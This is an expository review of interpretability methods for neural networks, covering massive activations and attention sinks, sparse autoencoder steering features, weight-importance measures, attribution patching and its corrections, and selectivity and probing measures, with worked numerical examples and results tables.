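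*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how massive activations help create attention sinks. An early MLP layer adds huge values to a few entries of the first token's vector. After normalisation before the next attention step, those entries dominate and the rest nearly vanish. The resulting vector is almost the same whatever the token was, and many heads learn to attend to it. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

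Normalisation also explains why the exact size matters so little. If the other entries have a combined length of 20, a massive entry of 2,000 makes up 99.99% of the vector's length after normalisation, and an entry of 200 still makes up 99.5%.

To test whether models need massive activations, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. The standard design had a largest activation of 3,818 and a perplexity of 10.1. Adding a normalisation step after each block cut the largest activation to 520, and a variant of that design cut it to 92. Perplexity was slightly better in both (9.8 and 10.0), and attention sinks were almost as common as in the standard design. Training without weight decay, which normally keeps weights small, raised the largest activation to 12,275 and made perplexity slightly worse. A trained model can therefore collapse when its massive activations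 are removed, even though a model with a different design would have performed as well without them.

The timing of attention sinks also counts against the simple view that massive activations cause them. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and at the same layer in Llama. But *Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) tested 50 prompts in Qwen3 and found that the sink formed at layer 3 for ten of them and at layer 7 for the other forty. Activation size jumped at layer 6 in both groups, so the sink came first for the ten prompts.

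In *Which the Eye Fears*, Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) suggest that later layers also make little use of the massive entries, which they call read-blindness. In four models of up to 2.56 billion parameters, the weights that read the residual stream were smaller for massive entries than for nearly all others. This held for the MLP's input weights and for the attention weights that produce queries (which determine what a position attends to) and values (which determine what a head copies), but not for those that produce keys (which determine what attracts attention).

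The weights still respond to massive entries, so "blindness" is too strong a word. Converting the scores back into weights shows that even in the layer that responds to a massive entry least, the value weights respond to it 53–65% as strongly as to an average entry, and the key weights 83–94% as strongly. Halving the response can't offset a value thousands of times larger. The better explanation for why massive activations carry no task information is that they barely change from prompt to prompt.

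### Features that detect and features that act

Researchers usually label a sparse autoencoder feature by looking at the text on which it is most active, but this only shows what the feature responds to. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) therefore uses separate scores for what a feature responds to and how it affects the model's output. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the feature's output vector most directly promotes.

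The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model continues the neutral phrase "In my experience,". They then compute

P = (1 − r/V) p

where p is the probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in P caused by the amplification.

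In Gemma-2-2B and 9B, features rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and those in the last third tended to show the reverse. One feature in layer 8 responded strongly to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it a little did nothing, and amplifying it a lot made the model repeat "school". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair.

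When Arad and colleagues kept only features with output scores of at least 0.9, the generated texts contained 1.1–1.4 of the intended tokens on average, up from 0.5–0.6. Removing the same number of features at random didn't help. Part of the gain comes from choosing later layers, which reached about 0.8 without any filtering. The test is also somewhat circular, because the output score and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens.

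AxBench, a separate steering benchmark, avoids that circularity and shows a smaller gain. On the 9B model, filtering raised the score of Arad and colleagues' features from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 (1.9-fold) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31 (1.2-fold). The advertised "2–3x" improvement is relative to the lower scores originally published with AxBench for autoencoder features. Still, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found, across several methods and tasks, that the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour aren't the best ones for steering it.

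Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, 2026) tested more directly whether activation frequency and strength explain a feature's importance. They gave Gemma-2-2B four tasks that depend on the prompt, such as copying a random sequence or applying a made-up rule, and selected features active on at least 90% of the examples. They removed each set of features together at the last token, using only examples the model had answered correctly. For comparison, they removed same-sized sets of other features with similar activation frequency and strength.

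Across three types of autoencoder, the selected features mattered more than features matched for frequency and strength in all 12 comparisons. In one case, removing nine selected features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing matched features left it at 93.6% on average. Features with similar frequency and strength can therefore have very different effects. But the match can't have been perfect. Hoang and colleagues had selected every feature that met their cut-offs, so the comparison features must have been active somewhat less consistently. Frequency measured on the task itself may still be a useful first filter.

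Hoang and colleagues also removed one feature at a time in different contexts and recorded how the logits changed. Of the 239 features selected for the four tasks, only three pushed the logits in a consistent direction. A feature that helps with copying, for example, has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Such a feature could easily get a low output score from Arad and colleagues' method, which uses a single neutral prompt and a fixed list of tokens. A low output score therefore doesn't show that a feature is unimportant, although a high one is good evidence that the feature can steer the output.

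### Large weights

Large weights can matter. A weight matrix combines many independent channels from input to output, each with a strength called a singular value. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) removed every channel in Mistral-7B's attention layers that was stronger than a random matrix would produce. Accuracy on the common-sense test HellaSwag fell from 81.4% to 25.6%, about the level of guessing.

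Removing a large number of weak channels from LLaMA-1-7B lowered its score on the same test by only 0.7 points, but lowered its score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, by 6–13 points. The weak channels therefore still matter for some tasks. Comparing this result with the removal of strong channels also exaggerates the importance of size, because the two experiments used different models and deleting a strong channel changes the matrix far more than deleting a weak one.

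The strength of an individual connection is a less reliable guide to its importance. A model has far more tokens and features than its residual stream has dimensions, so their vectors overlap. This can create strong but useless connections between unrelated tokens or features, which researchers call interference weights. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic studied these weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They multiplied the model's matrices to get about 331 million "virtual" weights, each directly linking one token, position or feature to another unit or to an output.

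When this model reads "ACETYLCHOLIN", the correct next token is "E". But the largest direct weight from the last token, "IN", promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. To separate such cases from useful weights, Turner and colleagues measure effectiveness, which is how much a weight changes the model's predictions. For a weight w that leads to output token j, it is

effectiveness = ½ w² E[ s² p_j (1 − p_j) ]

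where s is the activity of the weight's source, p_j is the probability of token j, and E is the average over text. A large weight has little effect if its target is implausible whenever its source is active. With s = 1, a weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 is over 200 times less effective than a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3.

Helpfulness, the average increase in the loss when a weight is removed, measures whether the weight improves predictions, which effectiveness doesn't. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful, and its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the strongest weights from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness moves "E" up to second place. Ranking by size sometimes works well, though. The largest weights from a feature for Chinese text promote the East Asian full stop and the first bytes of Chinese characters, and these weights improve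 predictions.

Across the whole model, helpful and harmful weights occur at every size. The weights with the largest effects on predictions are almost all helpful, while those with middling effects are a mixture. Turner and colleagues' explanation is that training puts strong pressure on a harmful weight to change if it greatly affects predictions, but little pressure if its effects barely reach the output. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, the total harm was only about 8% of the total benefit, so the model can tolerate a lot of noise from harmful weights.

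Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss more at every level of pruning. However, ranking weights by effectiveness takes far more work than ranking them by size. Turner and colleagues averaged effectiveness over about 537 million tokens, and their formulas rely on the model having one layer and no normalisation.

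## How do gradient-based attribution scores work, and when do they fail?

Multiplying a neuron's change in activation by its outgoing weight misses its effects through later layers. Attribution patching replaces the weight with a gradient, which accounts for every path from the component to the output.

### How one backward pass scores every component

Write M(a) for the output measure, such as the logit difference, when one component's activation is a. Patching changes that activation by δ, so its true effect is

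Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Attribution patching assumes that M keeps the slope it has at a. This gives the first-order Taylor estimate:

Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

The gradient ∇M(a) contains one slope for each entry of the activation. The dot product multiplies each slope by the change in that entry and adds up the results. Nanda proposed this formula in *Attribution Patching* as a fast approximation to activation patching. Kramár and colleagues note that engineers had already used similar formulas to prune networks.

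Attribution scores are fast to compute because backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, finds the slope of M at every component in one pass. It starts from a single output number and works back through the layers, using the gradient at each layer to compute the gradient at the one before. For each prompt pair, a researcher needs one forward pass on each prompt, which gives every δ, and one backward pass, which gives every gradient. Each component's score then takes only a dot product. For 100 prompt pairs in OLMo-7B, that makes 200 forward and 100 backward passes, whereas patching each neuron separately would take about 35 million forward passes.

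A gradient from the clean run estimates the effect of noising, and one from the corrupted run estimates the effect of denoising. Noising and denoising can rank heads very differently, so one score can't replace the other. For zero ablation, the change in activation δ is −a. Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of the estimates over many prompt pairs, because a component's positive and negative effects on different prompts would otherwise cancel.

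The output measure also needs a useful gradient. KL divergence, a common measure of how far a model's predictions have moved from the intact model's, is at its minimum of zero in the intact run. Its gradient there is zero, so every component would score zero.

### Scoring connections

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the method to edges, the connections between components. An edge from A to B matters if the change in A's output affects M by way of B's input. Its score is

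score(A → B) = (change in A's output) · (gradient of M at B's input)

The first factor depends only on A and the second only on B, so the same three passes supply both factors for every edge. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest scores. Syed and colleagues reported that this method outperformed all existing automated methods for finding circuits, which relied on real patches.

The number of dot products grows with the square of the number of components, but this is manageable for heads and whole MLP layers. Zhang and Wang scored the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds. When the components are single neurons, the dot products take up the largest share of the computation.

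### When the slope changes along the way

The straight-line estimate is wrong if the slope changes between a and a + δ. For example, if M(a) = a², a = 1 and δ = 2, the true effect is 3² − 1² = 8. The slope at a = 1 is 2, so attribution patching gives 2 × 2 = 4, half the true effect.

Integrated gradients uses the average slope along the path:

Δ = ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ) · δ dt

In the example, the slope rises steadily from 2 to 6, so its average is 4, and 4 × 2 gives the correct 8. The integral is exact for any smooth M, but in practice researchers approximate it from the slope at a few points, such as ten.

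Integrated gradients saves no compute over patching when it is applied to one component at a time, because each interpolation point takes a forward and a backward pass, while patching the component directly takes a single forward pass. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and Wang count 10,240 backward passes per prompt and estimate about 25 GPU-days per task. Patching every head would take 1,024 forward passes per prompt.

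Researchers can instead move all components along their paths together, so that ten points take only ten forward and ten backward passes. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, describes adding integrated gradients to the edge method as a way to find more faithful circuits. But the joint version divides the effect of patching all the components among them, including interactions, so a component's score can differ from the effect of patching it alone. Suppose M = ab, where a and b are the activations of two components, and both rise from 1 to 3. Patching only a raises M from 1 to 3, an effect of 2, which attribution patching estimates exactly. Along the joint path, the slope for a is b, which averages 2, and multiplying by a's change of 2 gives a score of 4. The score for b is also 4, and the two add up to 8, the effect of patching both. The joint version is therefore better suited to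 choosing a set of components than to estimating what each one does alone.

### Saturation

Softmax, the function that turns a head's scores into attention weights, is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and the first one's score is 6 points higher, which gives it a weight of 0.998. Patching in the corrupted key lowers that score by 8, so the weight falls to 0.119, a change of −0.88. But the slope at the starting point is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the change is −0.02.

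A gradient near zero shows only that small changes have little effect. The same is true in the flat regions between prompts. Kramár and colleagues found keys and queries in Pythia-12B that gradient-based scores ranked far too low, and patching many of these greatly changed the attention weights.

Their improved method, AtP*, avoids this error by computing the first step exactly. It computes the attention weights that the patched key or query would produce, subtracts the clean weights, and multiplies the result by the gradient at the weights. In the example, it would use the real change of −0.88. Doing this for all keys and queries takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

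### Cancellation

A component can raise the output by one route and lower it by another. Suppose its direct effect is −1.00 and its effect through a later layer is +0.90, for a total of −0.10. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by 10%, at +0.99, the estimated total is −0.01, which makes the component look ten times less important than it is.

AtP* addresses this with a step called GradDrop. For each layer in turn, it blocks the gradient through that layer and recomputes every score. It then adds up the absolute values of each component's scores and divides by the number of layers minus one, because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero. In a 12-layer model, the component above would score 1.00 with the later layer blocked, 0 with its own layer blocked and 0.01 with any one of the other ten blocked. Its final score is 1.10 / 11 = 0.10. The exact match with the true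 effect is a coincidence, but the component no longer ranks near the bottom.

GradDrop takes an extra backward pass for every layer. Kramár and colleagues highlight three neurons in Pythia-12B that ranked very low without it and much higher with it. The neurons' direct effects were 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times their total effects. The first two fit well with the explanation that direct and indirect effects cancel. The third has no direct effect, so any cancellation must be between indirect routes.

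Cancellation depends heavily on the prompts, so it causes less trouble when researchers average over many of them. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP* for a single pair of prompts. For many pairs, they recommend only the attention correction for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

### Normalisation and competition for attention

Normalisation causes a different error, which mostly affects large components such as the whole residual stream. Suppose the residual vector is (1, 0) on the clean prompt and (0, 1) on the corrupted one, and the next step divides it by its length. Patching in the corrupted vector gives a true result of (0, 1). But making (1, 0) slightly longer or shorter doesn't change the normalised vector, so the slope in that direction is zero. The linear estimate therefore adds the new content without removing the old, giving (1,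 1).

Nanda's fix is to hold the divisor at its clean value during the backward pass, which gives the correct (0, 1) here. In this simple setting, Kramár and colleagues calculate that the fix nearly always helps if the two vectors are more than 60 degrees apart and often hurts if they are closer. So the fix makes sense for whole residual vectors but not for single heads or neurons, which change the vector only a little.

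Softmax can also bias scores because attention weights must add up to 1. If o is a head's output and position i has weight w_i and content v_i, then the slope of the output with respect to that position's score is

w_i (v_i − o)

Suppose two positions carry the same content and each gets half of the attention. Then each value vector v_i equals the attention output o, so the slope of the output with respect to each attention score is zero. Lowering one score only moves attention to the other position, which supplies the same information. Zhang and Wang cite work on this bias by Edin and colleagues. Their method, GIM, removes the effect of this compensating shift from the backward pass.

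In this case, though, attribution patching is right about the effect of a single patch, since actually patching either key alone would also do little. It misses the keys' joint importance, just as patching one input at a time does for an OR gate. That may be why GIM, which aims at faithful circuits, was usually worse than plain attribution patching at scoring individual heads.

### Relevance patching

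Instead of correcting particular steps, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, changed the whole backward pass. Their method, relevance patching, keeps the change δ but multiplies it by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining predictions. The technique divides the output score among the components of each layer in turn, so that the total stays the same. In practice, the method follows ordinary backpropagation except at a few steps:

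| Step in the model | Rule in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | Treat the divisor as a constant |
| Activation function | Use output divided by input, not the local slope |
| Product of two signals (a gate) | Halve the gradient, so that the product doesn't count twice |

The rule for activation functions replaces the slope at one point with the average slope between zero and that point. GELU, a common activation function, dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, and its slope at −1 is −0.083. Patching a neuron's input from −1 to 2 raises its output by 2.11, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.25. The average slope between zero and −1, which is the output divided by the input, is 0.159. It predicts a rise of 0.48, which is still much too small but has the right sign.

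Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and relevance patching with real patching on 100 pairs of name-task prompts in eight models. The table gives each method's correlation with the true effects for four of the models, with attribution patching first.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
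| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

Relevance patching did better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the eight models. Both methods use two forward passes and one backward pass. The correlation of 0.01 probably overstates how bad attribution patching is on most MLP layers, because this kind of correlation is sensitive to extreme values and GPT-2's first MLP layer, which transforms the token embeddings, is known to cause problems for attribution patching.

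In a second test, relevance patching found circuits of sparse features for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M that were about as faithful as those from ten-step integrated gradients. The weak results on Qwen2-7B are more worrying because it was the largest model tested. Relevance patching also requires researchers to choose suitable rules for each architecture.

### Measuring the error with curvature

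Relevance patching gives no sign of which individual scores are wrong. Zhang and Wang tried to provide one by calculating the next term in the Taylor expansion:

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the component's activation. It describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes, including the effects of all later layers. The remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L is an upper bound on how fast H changes along the path. The remainder therefore shrinks faster than the main error term as the patch gets smaller.

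The reliability score compares the missing term with the estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

A score near zero means that curvature barely affects the estimate, and a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate itself. Adding the missing term gives the corrected estimate:

Δ̂ + ½ δᵀHδ

For M(a) = a², with a = 1 and δ = 2, the second derivative is 2, so the missing term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4. The first-order estimate is also 4, so the reliability score is 1 and the corrected estimate is 8. The correction is exact because a quadratic has no higher-order terms.

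The full Hessian is far too large to compute for most components, but the correction needs only the Hessian-vector product Hδ. A first backward pass computes the gradient. A second backward pass differentiates the dot product of that gradient with δ, which gives Hδ.

For large patches, one correction may not be enough. The multi-step version divides δ into K equal steps, recomputes the slope and curvature at the start of each, and adds up the corrected estimates. This reduces the upper bound on the remainder by a factor of K². In the saturated attention example, the true change was −0.88 and the linear estimate was −0.02. The reliability score is about 4, which clearly indicates that the linear estimate is unreliable. A single correction brings the estimate only to −0.10, while five steps bring it to −0.92.

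The warning works there because softmax is never completely flat. ReLU, another activation function, outputs exactly zero for all negative inputs. If a patch moves a neuron's input from −1 to 3, the slope and curvature at −1 are both zero, so neither the estimate nor the correction shows any effect.

### How much the correction helps

Zhang and Wang tested models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters on the name task, factual questions, and a "greater-than" task, in which a model has to complete a year so that a war ends after it began. For each task, they averaged the error over the five heads with the largest true effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of true effects.

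| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Not run |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
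| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% | Not run |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | Not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | Not run |

Five steps removed most of the error on the name task in three of the four models listed. On Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error. The factual task, where a random token replaced one word of the prompt, remained difficult with every method.

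Using more points alone is unlikely to fix the difficult cases, because some of the remaining error must have another source. Integrated gradients for one head at a time should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, but on the name task in Pythia-410M, its error was 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35.

Across all components, not only the top heads, the typical error depended strongly on the type of component:

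| Component | Model | Median error, attribution patching | Median error, one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | GPT-2 small | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| Attention heads | Pythia-410M | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Attention heads | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Attention heads | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| Neurons, before the activation function | Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Neurons, after the activation function | Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 4.0% |
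| Whole MLP layers | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 15.7% |
| Residual stream | Pythia-410M | 45.4% | 13.6% |

Attribution patching is most accurate for small parts of a model, because patching them changes the later layers' inputs only slightly. For about 2,500 sparse features in each of two layers of GPT-2 small, its estimates had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the true effects. Its errors are much larger for whole layers and residual vectors, but there are few enough of these to patch directly.

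### Does the error come from the component or from later layers?

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error arises in the layers after the component, so local fixes such as those in AtP* can't remove it. They compared the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the output through the whole network. The network-level curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimates with local curvature produced errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction.

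This comparison is less damaging to local repairs than it looks. If a neuron receives z and outputs h = f(z), the chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = M′(h) f″(z) + M″(h) f′(z)²

The first term, the local contribution, multiplies the activation function's curvature, f″(z), by M′(h), the effect of the neuron's output on M. Zhang and Wang write the local correction as ½ f″(z)δ², which leaves out M′(h). Neurons differ greatly in how much they affect the output, so curvature that isn't scaled by M′(h) would correlate poorly with the total even if the local term caused most of the error.

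Their own results for neurons suggest that it often does. Patching a neuron before or after its activation function has the same true effect, because the input determines the output. Yet the estimate's median error in Pythia-410M was 35.2% before the function and 4.3% after it. Only the first estimate has to approximate the activation function, so that function seems to cause most of the error. Kramár and colleagues had already recommended using the value after the function for this reason. Doing so requires no extra computation and removes more error than the Hessian correction. Residual vectors have no activation function of their own, so the curvature has to come from later steps, and Zhang and Wang's explanation fits better.

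They also compared their Hessian correction with AtP* and GIM on heads in Pythia-410M. The error fell from 4.4% to 2.9% with AtP*, 2.6% with GIM and 1.0% with the Hessian correction. But they had to write their own version of AtP*, and their description of GradDrop doesn't match the layer-by-layer procedure of Kramár and colleagues, so the AtP* result is weak evidence about the original method.

### Screen, flag and fix

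Zhang and Wang combine these tools in three steps. A researcher screens all components with attribution patching, flags those whose reliability score exceeds a threshold, and corrects only the flagged ones.

The score catches most large errors but also raises many false alarms. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the heads and neurons tested, including 89% of those with errors above 50%. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The best threshold also varies. On the name task in GPT-2 small, correcting components that scored above 0.1 captured 97% of the possible improvement with 28% of the compute. In three models, correcting only the heads that scored above 0.3 reduced the median error by 10% to 30%, whereas correcting every head reduced it by 72% to 90%.

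The correction hardly changed the overall order of the heads. Kendall's tau rose by at most 0.015 and sometimes fell slightly. The improvement was greater near the top of the ranking, where researchers decide which heads to include in a circuit. The table shows what share of the truly strongest heads each method found.

| Task and number of heads | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
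|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names, top 10 | 80% | 90% | – |
| GPT-2 small, names, top 20 | 95% | 100% | – |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than, top 5 | 70.1% | 72.5% | 83.2% |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than, top 20 | 49.1% | 49.1% | 53.8% |
| Pythia-410M, greater-than, top 5 | 76.0% | 80.4% | 79.6% |
| Pythia-410M, greater-than, top 20 | 49.8% | 51.0% | 51.3% |

For example, attribution patching had ranked the head for repeated tokens 27th, when its true rank was 7th. It had estimated the head's effect at 0.174, but the true effect was 0.765. The head's reliability score was 1.32, so the procedure flagged it, and the correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

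The five-step version found more faithful circuits than both edge attribution patching and its joint integrated-gradients version in five of six settings from the MIB benchmark, on both of the benchmark's summary measures. The exception was the name task in Gemma-2-2B, where joint integrated gradients was much better at finding helpful connections.

Correcting one component's attribution score takes a forward pass and two backward passes, while patching the component takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect. If a researcher has flagged a few heads, patching them is faster and more accurate than correcting their scores.

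The correction could take less computation if one Hessian-vector product served all components, and Zhang and Wang describe such a shortcut. But a joint product also includes interactions between components. In the M = ab example, the first-order estimate for a was already exact at 2, and the joint product would wrongly change it to 4. For single effects, the reliability score may therefore be most useful for choosing what to patch, although computing it separately for each component also takes a lot of computation.

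### When the estimates fail for a whole model

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found a model where attribution patching didn't give even the rough ranking that the corrections above assume. Vision-language-action models control robots by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. They studied two such models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, on tasks from a robotics benchmark. They altered the instructions, for instance by using synonyms, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", or deleting the text. They then used attribution patching to estimate the effect of each layer's attention output in the part of the model that generates movements, and checked some layers with real patches.

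| Model | Pearson correlation | Spearman rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 (p = 0.49) | 0.097 (p = 0.45) |
| π0.5, without reversed directions | 0.097 (p = 0.49) | 0.251 (p = 0.07) |

For GR00T N1.7, attribution patching gave nearly the same ranking as real patching. For π0.5, its estimates did not correlate significantly with the measured effects. The worst errors came from reversed directions. In four layers, attribution patching predicted small positive effects (0.0002 to 0.0013), while real patching found much larger negative ones (about −0.05 to −0.35). Wulff and Cangelosi suggest saturation or a threshold as the cause, but they didn't test this. Leaving out the reversed directions improved the rank correlation, but it still wasn't significant.

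The type of component can't explain the difference, because they patched attention outputs in both models. The models differ in several other ways, including how the instruction reaches the movement generator, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause. But good agreement in one model doesn't guarantee good agreement in another, even on the same tasks. Researchers can check the agreement in the model they are studying by patching a sample of its components, including some with low scores. They may also be able to use the exact effects they measure to correct the remaining estimates, as Zhang, Zheng and Wang propose.

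## Do selectivity, decodability and other information measures find the parts a model uses?

A gradient-based score estimates how much a component affects the output, while an information measure describes how closely the component's activity follows some property of the input, such as which digit an image shows. Researchers can compute an information measure from forward passes and labels alone, and a high value suggests a descriptive name for the component. But a component can carry information that the rest of the model never uses.

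### The measures and what they reward

Class selectivity compares a unit's average activation on its favourite class, μ_max, with its average on all the other classes, μ_rest. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, define it as

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

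For activations that are never negative, it runs from 0 (the same response to every class) to 1 (a response to one class only).

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, used three other measures. They first reduced each neuron's output to two states, on and off. If T is the neuron's state and Y is the class, the measures are

entropy: H(T) = −Σ P(t) log₂ P(t)
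mutual information: I(T; Y) = H(T) − H(T | Y)
KL selectivity: the largest value of D( P(T | Y = y) ‖ P(T) ) over all classes y

Entropy is high if the neuron is on about half the time. Mutual information subtracts the variation that remains once the class is known, leaving only the variation that depends on the class. KL selectivity uses KL divergence (D) to find the class that changes the neuron's behaviour most.

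A probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict a variable from activations. For classes, the usual score is accuracy, the number of correct predictions divided by the number of all predictions. For a numerical variable y with mean ȳ and predictions ŷ, it is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the mean.

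Suppose a network classifies ten equally common digits, and three of its neurons are always either fully on or off:

| The neuron is on for | Class selectivity | Entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | KL selectivity (bits) | Best probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 7 and nothing else | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 3.32 | 20% |
| Every even digit | 0.38 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| A random half of the images of each digit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10% |

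The first neuron is the most selective and the second has the most mutual information, but a probe does equally well using either one alone. The second and third neurons have the same entropy, although the third is useless for the task. None of the scores in the table depends on the neurons' outgoing weights, so setting those weights to zero would leave every score unchanged, even though the neurons could no longer affect the output.

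### Why later layers may ignore what a probe can read

Even when later layers use a variable, they may read it from a different direction than the probe does. Suppose a layer's activation is (s + n, n), where s is the variable of interest and n is unrelated noise. A probe can recover s perfectly by subtracting the second entry from the first. The next layer, however, might add the two entries to get s + 2n. Removing the probe's direction from the activation leaves (s/2 + n, s/2 + n), which still sums to s + 2n. The ablation therefore doesn't change the next layer's output, even though that layer uses s.

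In this kind of test, called amnesic probing, researchers remove the information that a probe can decode and check whether the model's behaviour changes. One round often leaves some of that information behind, so they train a new probe on what remains, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe can predict the variable. In the example, the second round would find the direction that the next layer uses. Each round also removes any other information along the same direction, so the fair comparison is with removing the same number of random directions.

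In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained ten recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, on a task with noisy motion and colour signals. A context signal indicated which of the two to report. The networks were about 87% accurate. Linear regression found one axis that predicted the motion signal with an R² of 0.77, one that predicted colour with 0.76, and one that predicted the context with more than 0.999. Removing any one of these axes at every time step changed accuracy by less than 0.5%.

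The networks must use the context, because it determines which signal they have to report. So the result shows only that they don't depend on that one axis of the hidden state. They may not need it because they receive the context signal again at every step.

Saha and colleagues then looked for larger sets of directions that were sufficient for each kind of decision. Removing a set of 15 directions for motion, out of 256, cut accuracy by about 39% on motion and less than 4% on colour. Removing the set for colour mainly cut accuracy on colour.

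The damage was also specific, which can't be explained just by fifteen directions carrying more information than one. Saha and colleagues measured specificity by subtracting the larger of the two unintended accuracy drops from the smaller of the two intended ones. This difference averaged 0.261 for the directions they had found, 0.010 when they repeated the search with shuffled labels, and 0.0009 for random directions with the same amount of stretching. The networks relied on specific directions for motion, but the best single axis for decoding motion was a poor guide to them.

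### The early tests on selective neurons

Researchers first tested these measures by ablation mainly in image classifiers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed units one at a time and compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, the rank correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers, and selectivity and importance were unrelated in later layers.

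Overall accuracy can hide damage to a single class. In a network with a thousand equally common classes, a unit whose removal cuts accuracy on one class from 80% to 40% lowers overall accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found that removing any single unit from networks trained on large image collections left overall accuracy intact but significantly damaged particular classes.

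Selectivity was a weak guide even to how much ablating a unit harmed its worst-affected class. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reports a correlation of only about 0.22 in magnitude between the two. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant.

Amjad and colleagues removed neurons cumulatively instead, starting with those that scored highest or lowest on an information measure. They expected single removals to show little, because large networks often hold the same information in several neurons. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) had found that different units represented some features redundantly. Removing two neurons together often did more damage than the two separate removals combined.

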